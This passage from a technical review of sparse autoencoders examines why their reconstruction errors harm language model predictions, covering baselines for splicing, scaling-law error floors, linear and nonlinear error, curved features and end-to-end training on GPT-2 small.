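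At other layers, the mixtures matched the SAEs less closely, though they were generally closer than isotropic noise. According to the blog version of the study, an SAE's KL divergence was sometimes higher than the cov-random mixture's and sometimes lower. The variation could come from the baseline, the SAEs or the layers, and Lee and Heimersheim did not determine which. They also relied mainly on averages over 2 million tokens. When they looked at individual perturbations, the mixtures generally changed the output more than isotropic noise did, but the pattern was less clear. The averages could therefore match despite the large token-by-token differences that Gurnee had found.

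Later accounts often give a stronger version of the result. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that the effect Gurnee found "disappears" under a different baseline, and credits this finding to two studies, one by Heimersheim and Mendel and one by Lee and Heimersheim. Heimersheim and Mendel didn't test SAE errors. Lee and Heimersheim's results support the claim for average KL divergence at layer 6 of one model, and a weaker claim for the other layers.

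The mixtures don't perfectly match SAE errors either. When an SAE misses a feature, it removes part of the activation, as the difference directions do, whereas a mixture mostly adds unrelated content and leaves the activation in place. If removal is especially harmful, as Lindsey's results suggest, an ideal baseline would remove about as much of the original activation as the SAE does. That might make SAE errors look even more ordinary, including at the layers where they still did more harm than the mixtures.

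### Activations built from latents

If sums of latents don't behave like real activations, a splice could harm the model by giving it a vector it can't process normally, even when the squared error is small. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this by building synthetic activations from the latents of Bloom's SAE at layer 1 of GPT-2 small. They began with the active latents of a real activation and replaced them with others, using three methods:

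- Choose the new latents at random.
- Match each latent with one that is active about equally often.
- Match how often the strongest latent is active, then choose the other latents so that their angles to it resemble those in the real activation.

In all three cases, the new latents inherited the values of the old ones. Giglemiani and colleagues then moved real activations towards the synthetic ones and recorded where the model's last-layer activation changed fastest. They did this 1,000 times for each main type of target and compared the results with those for real targets using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. The KS statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

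| Target | Average distance at the fastest change | KS, fixed steps | KS, steps relative to target distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Latents matched by angle | 21.7 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Latents matched by frequency | 24.9 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Latents chosen at random | 25.7 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Artificial activation (normal distribution) | 26.2 | 0.44 | 0.62 |

When the steps had a fixed length, synthetic activations resembled real ones most when their latents had realistic angles. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that a real activation is more than an arbitrary "bag" of latents. But the synthetic activations with matched angles were also closer to the starting point than those matched by frequency, and a closer target can produce an earlier change. When the steps were proportional to the distance, latents chosen at random did slightly better than either other type.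 This part of the evidence for structure among latents is therefore weak. All the directions are also calculated by subtracting the starting activation, which is the flaw that Lee and Heimersheim identified.

The evidence from plateaus is stronger. Giglemiani and colleagues started from each type of activation, moved towards an artificial target, and recorded when the last-layer activation had changed by more than 20. Reaching that threshold took the largest perturbations for real activations and the smallest for synthetic sums of latents matched by frequency. Sums matched by angle needed about the same perturbation as draws from a normal distribution. Neither kind of sum had the pronounced plateau found around real activations.

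A further test suggests that splicing does not push activations off their plateaus. When the SAE encoded a real activation and decoded it as usual, the reconstruction had a plateau. Moving towards a reconstruction also had almost the same effect as moving towards the real activation, with a KS statistic of only 0.02 for fixed steps. The synthetic activations failed because of which latents they combined, and reconstruction error contributed little.

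An ordinary reconstruction therefore seems to keep much of what makes an activation realistic to the model, at least at this layer. But the experiments can't show whether reconstructions at later layers still have plateaus, because Bloom's SAEs are less accurate there and the experiments covered only the last token of ten-token passages.

An artificial activation can match the covariance of natural ones and still be unrealistic. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, compared natural activations with normally distributed ones with matching covariance in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. Natural activations usually grew longer as they passed through a layer, while the artificial ones often shrank. At the layer that best separated the two in each model, a natural activation grew more than an artificial one between 96.5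 and 99.7 per cent of the time. After more layers, the artificial activations grew at nearly the natural rate, which the researchers interpret as error correction.

These results show that an SAE error could match the covariance of the cov-random mixture baseline and still differ from it in ways that affect the model. They don't invalidate the baseline, because Lee and Heimersheim used artificial activations only to choose the direction of a perturbation, which they added to a real activation.

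### Squared error and realistic directions

Gurnee's measurements still show that squared error understates the harm an SAE does. The SAE reconstructions increased the loss two to four times as much as isotropic points with exactly the same squared error. The corrected baselines explain this difference by showing that realistic errors of any kind, including SAE errors, do more harm than isotropic ones. Gurnee proposed that researchers report the KL divergence caused by random noise beside that caused by the SAE as a standard test. With a mixture as the noise, this test would show whether an SAE's errors are worse than ordinary variation between activations, but a good score wouldn't mean that they are harmless.

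Squared error can also be misleading when comparing SAEs of the same kind. Lee and Heimersheim rescaled the errors of several ordinary SAEs to the same length and found that errors from sparser SAEs changed the model's predictions more. A sparser SAE may therefore harm the model more both because its errors are usually longer and because errors of the same length do more harm.

The directions of individual latents show a similar pattern. Every type of SAE latent that Lee and Heimersheim tested had more effect than isotropic noise, but only some had more effect than the cov-random mixture. Latents from sparser SAEs had the most effect, though the blog version notes that this may simply be because they align better with the directions in which activations vary most. Having more effect than isotropic noise is therefore weak evidence that the model computes with a latent.

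More recent experiments have found that models do respond differently to feature directions, although the effect is modest. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, studied six models with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. They perturbed an early layer along one candidate feature direction, along another, and along mixtures of the two, then measured how large each perturbation had to be to produce a set change near the end of the model. If the two directions need perturbations of size $s_1$ and $s_2$ on their own, they model a mixture with components $v_1$ and $v_2$ as reaching the threshold when

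$$\left(\frac{v_1}{s_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{v_2}{s_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

With $p = 2$, the boundary is an ellipse and neither direction is special, but when $p$ is above 2, a perturbation is less effective if it is split between the two directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured a $p$ of about 2.3 for directions that separated pairs of prompts differing in one concept, such as gender. SAE latents gave a smaller value that was still above 2, while random directions and the principal components of the activations gave about 2.

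When $s_1$ and $s_2$ are equal, an even mixture has to be $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as large as a perturbation along one direction, which is about 5 per cent larger with $p = 2.3$. If the formula held for an even mixture of 100 directions, the mixture would have to be 35 per cent larger. How an error is divided among features may therefore matter, as the commenter on Gurnee's post suggested, but the measured effect for two directions is far too small to explain Gurnee's ratios.

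The result also limits how much a better distance measure could help. A squared error weighted by the model's sensitivity in each direction would correct for the ignored dimensions in Gurnee's example. But any such measure gives $p = 2$, so for errors large enough to leave the plateau, it would not account for the extra harm done when they are concentrated on a few features.

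## What the unexplained error consists of

An SAE's error may contain something the model needs even if it does no more harm than other realistic errors of the same size. A complete account of a model therefore has to include what the error consists of. The error's content also determines whether a larger SAE would capture it. Researchers often call the missing part "dark matter", but they have used the term in two senses.

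### Two meanings of "dark matter"

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for July 2024, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah used the term "dark matter" for features too rare for an SAE to find. He described an SAE that had found 13 million features in Claude, some of which represented San Francisco neighbourhoods. Claude also had information about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections, and Olah estimated that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places. He concluded that Claude probably had at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE had found. He compared dictionary learning to a telescope that shows only the brightest stars, and thought the rarest features might stay out of reach without far more efficient methods.

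*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) describes a similar finding by Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million latents had features for only about 60 per cent of them.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses "dark matter" to mean all the variance that an SAE leaves unexplained. This may include rare features, but also structure that no standard SAE could capture.

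A model can have a lot of dark matter in Olah's sense but little in the other sense. An SAE can miss a feature that is active on one token in ten million with almost no increase in average squared error. But if there were a hundred million such features, an average of ten would be active on each token, which is a noticeable share when an SAE typically uses 50 to 100 latents per token.

### A floor under the squared error

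Gao and colleagues found evidence of variance that might stay unexplained at any width. As they increased the number of latents, the squared error followed a curve that levels off at a constant much better than one that keeps falling towards zero. They hadn't expected this. For SAEs trained on GPT-4 with $n$ latents, $k$ of them active on each token, they fitted

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26\ln k \,-\, 0.017\ln n \,-\, 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} \;+\; e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085\ln k}.$$

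Here $L$ is the FVU. The first term shrinks as the SAE gets wider, and shrinks faster when more latents are active. The second term doesn't contain $n$, so it is a floor that a wider SAE can't lower. With 32 active latents, the formula gives an FVU of 42 per cent for 131,000 latents, 30 per cent for 16.8 million, and 20 per cent for an unlimited number. With 128 active latents, the floor is still 18 per cent.

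The floor can't be absolute because, as Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation with a single active latent by having a latent for every possible direction. Such an SAE would reveal nothing about the model. The constant term therefore describes error that falls too slowly for the decline to show over the widths they tested.

One suggested cause of the unexplained error is unstructured noise, which would make the error appear to level off as SAEs grow. Suppose an SAE covers $d$-dimensional noise with $n$ points and always picks the nearest. Even with the best placement, the squared error falls only as $n^{-2/d}$, so in 1,000 dimensions, a thousand times as many points would reduce it by 1.4 per cent. But a long enough tail of rare features could also flatten the curve, because each additional latent would then explain very little. We therefore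 can't tell from the curve's shape alone whether the remaining error comes from noise or rare features.

### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues studied SAE errors in Llama 3.1 8B and the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, using SAEs from the public collections Llama Scope and Gemma Scope. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier to reconstruct, leaving about 247,000 activations. For each SAE, they fitted linear regressions to 150,000 activations and tested them on the remaining 97,000.

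They tried to predict both the squared length of the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ and the error vector itself:

$$\lVert e \rVert^2 \approx a^{\top}x, \qquad e \approx Bx.$$

Here $a$ is a vector, $B$ is a square matrix, and each regression also has a constant term. If the errors were patternless, neither regression would work.

Engels and colleagues report that a regression on the activation accounted for 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the error's length ($R^2$). The predictions were best in the middle layers and worse in the first and last few. In most layers, the full activation predicted the error's length much better than the token's identity, the number of active latents, the activation's length or the model's loss. The token's identity did better only in the first few layers.

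The error vector was harder to predict, with an $R^2$ between 15 and 72 per cent. $R^2$ was lower for wider SAEs and for those with more active latents.

Shrinkage explains only part of the error that the regression predicted. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10 per cent shorter than the true activations. If the regression had only restored this missing length, its predicted errors would have pointed in the same direction as the activations, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the similarity was about 0.5.

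Larger SAEs also tended to do worst on the same tokens as smaller ones, although their error was lower. Among SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's error on that token well.

### Why missing features are linearly predictable

Suppose an activation is a sum of perpendicular features and an SAE has learned all but one of them. The error is then exactly the missing feature's contribution. Projecting the activation onto the missing direction recovers that contribution, and the regression can learn to do this because projection is linear. The SAE can't, because it has no latent for that direction.

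The length of the error is predictable for a similar reason. Suppose missing feature $i$ has direction $y_i$ and always has strength $s_i$ when active, and let $a = \sum_i s_i y_i$. Each active missing feature adds $s_i \times s_i$ to the prediction, the same amount it adds to the squared length of the error. If a feature's strength varies, the prediction is only approximate. For example, a feature that has strength 1 half the time and 3 the other half adds 1 or 9 to the squared length, but a weight of 2.5 gives predictions of 2.5 or 7.5, which are right only on average.

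Engels and colleagues therefore split the error into two parts. Linear error is $Bx$, the part that the regression predicts, and nonlinear error is the rest, $e - Bx$. They propose that an SAE's error comes from three sources:

- features that the SAE hasn't learned
- dense structure, meaning anything in the activation that isn't a sparse sum of directions
- mistakes that the SAE makes with the features it has learned

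They suspect that linear error contains mostly unlearned features and dense structure, and that nonlinear error contains mostly the SAE's own mistakes.

To test this interpretation on activations with known features, the researchers took the reconstructions from a Gemma Scope SAE, which are sums of its own latents, and ran them through the same SAE again. They hid some latents to imitate unlearned features, added noise to the input to imitate dense structure, and added noise to the output to imitate the SAE's mistakes. Their estimate of the dense part correlated with the input noise at 0.98, and their estimate of the SAE's mistakes correlated with the output noise at 0.90.

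### Missing features can look nonlinear

The split is less reliable if features have overlapping directions. Features in superposition can't all be perpendicular, so projecting onto a missing direction also picks up other features.

In an extreme case, the learned and unlearned features are uncorrelated and both spread evenly over every direction. Let the unlearned features make up a share $s$ of the activation's variance. The best linear prediction of the error is then $sx$, which accounts for only a share $s$ of the error. The nonlinear error is

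$$s(1-s)$$

as a share of the activation's variance. If $s$ is 0.3, the regression classifies 70 per cent of the error as nonlinear, even though all of it comes from unlearned features with ordinary linear directions.

Engels and colleagues seem to have run into this effect. In another test, they built artificial activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time. They simulated an SAE by leaving out some directions, and because they added no noise, they hoped to find no nonlinear error. Instead, the variance explained by the simulated reconstruction and the linear prediction together followed a parabola that was lowest when they left out an intermediate number of directions. The formula $s(1-s)$ gives a similar curve, with nonlinear error highest at $s = 0.5$.

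They suggest that the test failed because random directions lack the structure of real SAE latents, which would also explain why the more realistic test succeeded. But the realistic test used only features that an SAE had already separated, and the features it hasn't learned may overlap more. A high nonlinear error could therefore come from the SAE's mistakes or from unlearned features that overlap with others. Even if the nonlinear error is low, many features could still be missing, because the regression can predict those that don't overlap.

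### Nonlinear error in wider SAEs

The effect of width gives better evidence about what nonlinear error contains. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, wider SAEs with the same L0 had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues saw the same pattern for individual tokens. Nonlinear error did fall when more latents were active.

If nonlinear error came entirely from crowded, unlearned features, it should have shrunk as wider SAEs learned more of them. For example, a fall in $s$ from 0.3 to 0.2 would reduce $s(1-s)$ from 0.21 to 0.16. The features the wider SAEs learned seem to have been part of the linear error instead, as expected under Engels and colleagues' interpretation.

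Nonlinear error could still contain unlearned features, because features too rare for even the widest SAE to learn would have stayed in the error at every width. At four other layers, two in each Gemma model, nonlinear error did fall somewhat as the SAEs got wider, but there were too few SAEs at these layers to establish a clear trend.

When Engels and colleagues extrapolated the layer 20 trends beyond the widest SAE, the total error levelled off above the nonlinear error. Some linear error would therefore remain at any width, which they attribute to dense structure. They suggest adding a small dense channel alongside the SAE to carry the directions it fails to learn. Delisle and Tan's bypass for the first principal component is a one-dimensional version of this.

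### Training, splicing and prediction tests

Engels and colleagues also tested whether linear and nonlinear error behave differently, first by predicting the squared length of each from the activation. The prediction was notably better for linear error than for nonlinear error. For the whole activation, it was almost perfect, as we would expect if activations are mostly sums of nearly perpendicular features. By this test, nonlinear error looks less like such a sum than linear error does.

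To compare the linear and nonlinear parts of the error, researchers trained a new SAE on each. The errors came from an SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60, chosen because its linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size. After about 100 million tokens, the SAE trained on nonlinear error left about 59% of the variance in its input unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error. Its latents were also less interpretable. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each latent and used it to predict where the latent would be active, and these predictions were about 5 percentage points less accurate for the latents from nonlinear error.

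These differences are small. The SAE still explained about 41 per cent of the variance in the nonlinear error, so this part appears to have considerable sparse structure. But the structure needn't consist of features the language model uses. If the original SAE had learned a slightly wrong direction for one latent, its error would contain the same unwanted vector whenever that latent was active. A second SAE could learn that vector as if it were a feature.

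Splicing in the reconstruction plus either its linear or its nonlinear error shows how much each part contributes to the loss gap. Each addition closed the gap roughly in proportion to the size of the error added, though linear error may have had slightly more effect than its size predicts. Nonlinear error therefore also contributes to the gap. Squared error predicts the loss increase fairly well when comparing linear with nonlinear error, but not when comparing SAE errors with isotropic noise.

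Part of the error at layer 20 could also be predicted from earlier in the network. SAE reconstructions of the earlier residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output each predicted 6 to 10 per cent of the total error and 4 to 14 per cent of the nonlinear error. Circuit researchers might use such predictions to trace a small part of an error node back to earlier latents, but most of it would stay unexplained.

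The layer 20 SAE's own output did much better, predicting half of the nonlinear error. Nonlinear error is bound to be related to the SAE's output, though, because it is what remains of the activation after subtracting both that output and the linear prediction.

### Rare features and medical text

If SAEs leave so much unexplained mainly because they have too few latents, an SAE of the same width should explain more when trained on a narrower range of text, which contains fewer features. O'Neill and colleagues tested this by training JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of both Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens). They compared these SAEs with Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google had trained on general text.

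At every level of sparsity, the medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20 per cent more of the variance than Gemma Scope and recovered more of the loss. Their latents were also more specific. One stood for infectious mononucleosis and another for taste sensations, while the Gemma Scope latents that responded to the same kind of text included one for the word "often" and one for the articles "a" and "an". The medical SAEs' errors were harder to predict linearly, as expected if the additional latents captured features that Gemma Scope missed.

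The results support the idea that a limited number of latents causes much of the linear error, but other differences could have contributed. SAEs generally do better on text that resembles their training data, and O'Neill and colleagues had put all the questions in the same format. The earlier objection to narrow tests also applies here, since good reconstruction on a small range of text is weak evidence of how the model handles other text.

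The effect on nonlinear error is less clear. O'Neill and colleagues report a higher nonlinear FVU for the medical SAEs, but describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear. Nonlinear FVU is a share of the activation's variance, so a higher value would mean that the nonlinear error itself had grown, not just its share of a smaller total error. They conclude that a moderately large SAE can learn all the features that a narrow domain requires. This goes beyond the evidence, because unlearned features can also contribute to nonlinear error.

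### Curved features

An SAE may also reconstruct activations poorly because some features aren't single directions. Engels and colleagues had earlier found that Mistral and Llama models represent some concepts as circles. In the *Circuits Updates*, Olah gives the days of the week as an example. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, it may be using a continuous curve rather than seven separate features. Such a feature can still be linear in that it adds to other features and its vector grows longer as the feature becomes more intense. Olah warns against treating its principal components beyond the first few as noise, because the model may need them to distinguish nearby points.

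If a curved feature forms a circle, an SAE can reconstruct every point exactly with four latents, which point in the positive and negative directions of two perpendicular axes. At most two are active at a time. Alternatively, the SAE can place many latents around the circle and use only the one nearest each point. The average squared error is then 5 per cent of the squared radius with eight evenly spaced latents, and 1.3 per cent with 16.

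In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on this kind of data. (A manifold is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent.) The SAEs could lower their total loss slightly by tiling the circle with more latents, each active less often. This is partly because the L1 penalty grows with the sum of the latents' values. On a circle of radius 1, the values of the four axis latents add up to 1.27 on average, whereas a latent that points straight at the activation needs a value of only 1. A wider SAE may therefore use some of its extra latents to divide a curve it has already learned into finer pieces instead of learning rare features.

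Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, looked for signs of curvature in real activations. They measured the error of 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and calculated how quickly it fell with width at each layer. They then used separate text to estimate two properties of each layer's activations:

- Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which an activation can vary locally.
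- Curvature is how far nearby activations depart from a flat surface.

In layers with higher curvature, adding latents generally reduced the error more slowly. Zaher and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 9B, curvature alone accounted for 93 per cent of the variation between layers in this rate, or 87 per cent when they predicted each layer from the others. Curvature changes with depth, so it might have predicted the rate only because it reflects a layer's position. To check, they held out blocks of neighbouring layers. Curvature and intrinsic dimension together predicted the rates in those blocks with an $R^2$ of 0.83 in one model and 0.96 in the other, better than any of the smooth functions of depth they tried.

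Intrinsic dimension and curvature rise and fall together in real activations, so Zaher and colleagues also generated 150 artificial manifolds in which they could vary each separately. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on these manifolds. For manifolds with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in how fast the error fell as SAE width increased, and curvature for 9 per cent. Curvature accounted for more of the variation in the error that remained at the largest width, 51 per cent compared with 23 per cent for intrinsic dimension.

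This may explain Gao and colleagues' floor. Any combination of $k$ latents lies in a flat space of at most $k$ dimensions. A curved surface bends away from that space, and the gap grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance. With more latents, each flat piece can cover a smaller area, so the error should keep falling, but slowly.

The SAEs reconstructed the perfectly flat manifolds almost without error. This is expected because these manifolds had at most 16 dimensions and the SAEs could use 32 latents at once. A language model's activations may vary along more dimensions than an SAE has active latents, and then even flat structure would leave an error.

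The evidence from Gemma is also indirect. Most layers had SAEs of only two widths, so Zaher and colleagues could estimate a floor at just six layers. In both models, the floors were higher where curvature and intrinsic dimension were higher, but this comparison covers only three layers in each. They caution that they haven't shown the floor would persist at unlimited width. High measured curvature also doesn't prove that individual features are curved. Sparse sums of straight features form many flat pieces that meet at angles, and a measurement that covers several pieces could register the angles as curvature.

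### Mistakes with learned features

An SAE can also have the right latents and still use them badly. In *Replacing SAE Encoders with Inference-Time Optimisation* (2024), Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind separated the encoder's choices from the quality of the dictionary. He discarded the encoder, kept the decoder's directions fixed, and searched for the best sparse combination for each activation with an algorithm called gradient pursuit:

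1. Start with no active latents.
2. Activate the latent whose direction best matches the part of the activation that remains unexplained.
3. Adjust the values of all the active latents to reduce the error.
4. Repeat until the number of active latents reaches the limit.

On a one-layer model, this recovered more of the loss than the original encoders did at the same sparsity. Random directions did very poorly, so the quality of the dictionary still mattered a great deal. Smith also found that a dictionary trained with an L0 of 99 gave the best results even when he allowed far fewer active latents.

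Engels and colleagues applied gradient pursuit to SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, allowing as many latents on each token as the original encoder used. This lowered the total FVU by 3 to 5 per cent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. They suggest that gradient pursuit mainly corrected simple errors such as shrinkage.

The result counts somewhat against the proposal that nonlinear error consists mostly of the SAE's own mistakes. If the encoder's choices were the main problem, a better search should have reduced nonlinear error. Gradient pursuit isn't guaranteed to find the best combination, so some encoder error may remain. The mistakes could also be in the decoder's directions, which the search leaves fixed. Brief fine-tuning, which changes the SAE's weights, removes some of the added loss.

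Alternatively, the limit on active latents may cause much of the nonlinear error. If an activation contains 100 features and the SAE can use only 60 latents, it has to leave some features out even if it has a latent for every one. Whether it omits a given feature depends on how strong the others are, so the error isn't a linear function of the activation. Such an error would fall as L0 rises, might change little with width, and would remain after a better search at the same L0. Engels and colleagues observed all three patterns in the middle layers. But in Gao and colleagues' fit for GPT-4, raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 lowers the floor only from 20 to 18 per cent, so at least at that layer, most of the floor must have some other cause.

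## Training autoencoders on the model's output

When an SAE limited to a few active latents can't fully reconstruct an activation, the error does least harm in the directions to which the later layers are least sensitive. Squared error doesn't account for this sensitivity, so Braun and colleagues instead trained SAEs to minimise the change in the model's output, as Cunningham and colleagues had proposed.

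They argue that squared error lets an SAE waste capacity on patterns the model doesn't use. They suspect this is one reason error nodes account for so much of the behaviour in the circuits of Marks and colleagues. They want an SAE to find "functionally important" features, which help explain the model's behaviour on its training distribution. Such an SAE should preserve the model's predictions with fewer active latents per token and fewer latents overall.

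### Three losses

Let $x^{(k)}$ be the residual stream at layer $k$ of the original model, and $\hat{x}^{(k)}$ the residual stream at the same layer after splicing an SAE into layer $l$. Let $p$ and $q$ be the next-token distributions of the original and spliced models. Let $f$ be the SAE's latent values. Braun and colleagues compared SAEs trained on three losses.

A local SAE minimises the usual squared error at its own layer:

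$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = \lVert x^{(l)} - \hat{x}^{(l)} \rVert_2^2 + \phi\,\lVert f \rVert_1.$$

An end-to-end SAE has no reconstruction term. It minimises the KL divergence between the two models' predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL}(q, p) + \phi\,\lVert f \rVert_1.$$

A downstream SAE is an end-to-end SAE with an extra term for the squared error at the layers after the splice:

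$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \text{KL}(q, p) + \phi\,\lVert f \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{x}^{(k)} - x^{(k)} \rVert_2^2.$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $\phi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the downstream term. The sum starts at layer $l+1$, so even the downstream SAE isn't trained to reconstruct the activation it replaces.

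### From the output back to the dictionary

In training an end-to-end SAE, the gradient is simplest for $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, and for small errors the order of the two distributions makes no difference.

1. Run the original model and record $p$.
2. Splice in $\hat{x}$ at layer $l$ and run the remaining layers. They produce a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into $q$.
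3. Calculate the gradient of the divergence with respect to the logits, which is simply $q - p$.
4. Carry it back through the later layers. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to $\hat{x}$, the gradient at the splice is $g = J^{\top}(q - p)$. The gradient passes through the model's weights, but the weights stay frozen.
5. Update the SAE. The gradient for the direction $d_i$ of latent $i$ is $f_i\,g$, and the gradient for the latent's value is $d_i \cdot g$ plus the penalty. If the latent is active, the gradient continues into the encoder.

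Through attention, $g$ also includes contributions from predictions at later tokens.

When the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ is small, $g$ is approximately $-Fe$, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix that relates activations to KL divergence. The corresponding gradient for squared error is $-2e$. End-to-end training therefore corrects the SAE's errors strongly in directions that affect the predictions and almost not at all in other directions.

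In the two-token model where the log-odds are 3 times the activation's second coordinate, the first coordinate has no effect on the output. If the activation is $(10, 1)$ and the reconstruction is $(9, 0)$, the squared-error gradient is $(-2, -2)$ and corrects both coordinates equally, but the KL gradient is $(0, -1.36)$ and corrects only the second. In the end-to-end loss, only the sparsity penalty therefore keeps the reconstruction's first coordinate from drifting to any value.

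### Results on GPT-2 small

Braun and colleagues trained SAEs, each starting with 46,080 ReLU latents, on the residual stream entering layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small. They used 400,000 passages of 1,024 tokens from OpenWebText and varied the sparsity penalty to trace the trade-off between L0 and the loss gap. The table lists the SAEs they compared most closely. A latent counts as alive if it was active at least once in 500,000 tokens.

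| Layer | Type | L0 | Alive latents | Loss gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Local | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | Local | 18.4 | 18,000 | 0.101 |
| 2 | End-to-end | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | End-to-end | 18.6 | 20,000 | 0.043 |
| 2 | Downstream | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 2 | Downstream | 17.9 | 15,000 | 0.039 |
| 6 | Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | Local | 42.8 | 21,000 | 0.228 |
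| 6 | End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | End-to-end | 39.7 | 25,000 | 0.099 |
| 6 | Downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
| 10 | Local | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
| 10 | Local | 74.9 | 28,000 | 0.202 |
| 10 | End-to-end | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | Downstream | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

At layer 6, a local SAE needed 69 active latents to keep the loss gap to about 0.14 nats, while an end-to-end SAE needed 28. At any matched L0 between 50 and 300, both kinds of output-trained SAE had less than 45 per cent of the local SAE's loss gap.

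The improvement at layer 10 looks smaller when we compare SAEs with similar numbers of active latents than when we compare SAEs with similar loss. With 60 to 75 active latents, the end-to-end SAE's loss gap was 65 per cent of the local SAE's. To reach about the same gap, the local SAE needed 2.6 times as many active latents, much the same ratio as at layer 6. The local SAE's loss falls slowly at layer 10 as the number of active latents grows, so it needs many more of them to match even a modest reduction in loss.

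The results also held for TinyStories-1M, a one-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, although Braun and colleagues ran fewer experiments on it.

End-to-end and downstream SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as local SAEs. On one A100 graphics processor, a local SAE at layer 6 took 4 hours 45 minutes, an end-to-end SAE took 11 hours 20 minutes, and a downstream SAE took four minutes more. The downstream term adds little time because the later activations have to be computed anyway. The extra training time is largest for early layers, where the forward and backward passes cover more of the model.

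Training local SAEs with more compute, using either 76,800 latents or twice as much text, did not noticeably improve their trade-off, so the difference remained. Braun and colleagues had also chosen the general design and training settings to suit the local SAE, then reused them for the other two types.

The local SAE was weak by later standards because it used ReLU with an L1 penalty. Delisle and Tan's TopK SAE for GPT-2, also trained on squared error, had a gap just over half as large at a similar L0, although at a different layer and on different text. Some of the improvement from end-to-end training may come from fixing problems, such as shrinkage, that a better activation function would also fix.

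### Where the local latents went

To find latents on which local SAEs might waste capacity, Braun and colleagues placed the latents of a local SAE and a downstream SAE on one two-dimensional map. They then looked for regions that contained mostly latents from one of the two SAEs.

At layer 6, one region contained latents for the words "by" and "from". The downstream SAE's latents responded to these words in many contexts, while the local SAE had separate latents for phrases such as "led by", "killed by" and "Posted by". The local SAE's latents also tended to be closer to their nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, a sign of feature splitting. The average cosine similarity between nearest neighbours was 0.04 higher than in the downstream SAE and 0.17 higher than in the end-to-end SAE.

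Some of this splitting captures distinctions that the model could use to predict text. Another region had 67 local latents and 3 downstream ones, most of which raised the probability of words that open a new sentence. One local latent responded to full stops in recipes, where "Then" or "Afterwards" is likely to follow, and another to full stops in technical writing, where "Additionally" is more likely. The downstream SAE also did some splitting, with 48 latents in a region for document boundaries and line breaks where the local SAE had 2.

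Layer 10 gives the clearest example of wasted capacity. A cluster of 593 latents in the local SAE, compared with 2 in the downstream SAE, pointed partly away from the first principal component, the direction dominated by the massive activations on the first token. The local SAE reproduced this component accurately at every position. The downstream SAE reproduced it accurately only on the first token, where the correlation between the true and reconstructed values was 0.996, compared with 0.26 elsewhere.

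Braun and colleagues tested whether the model needed the component on the other tokens by replacing its value there with the value from a different text. This produced a KL divergence of only 0.01 nats, less than for any of the next 29 principal components. The local SAE had therefore used latents to represent a direction that varies a lot but has little effect on the predictions. But the 593 latents are less than 2 per cent of the 33,000 alive in that dictionary, so this one direction can't account for the whole improvement.

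### Another route to the same output

Without a reconstruction term, the end-to-end loss constrains only the final predictions, so an SAE may produce a vector that leads to the right output through computations the original model doesn't perform. For instance, the SAE might use a transformation in a later layer that normally serves another purpose.

Suppose a model's log-odds are $u + v$, where $u$ and $v$ are two coordinates of the activation, and in ordinary text both are always 1. The reconstructions $(1, 1)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(5, -3)$ all give log-odds of 2 and a KL divergence of zero, but only the first occurs in the model, so minimizing squared error would select it. The end-to-end loss differs between them only through the sparsity penalty, so which one the SAE learns may depend on its random starting weights.

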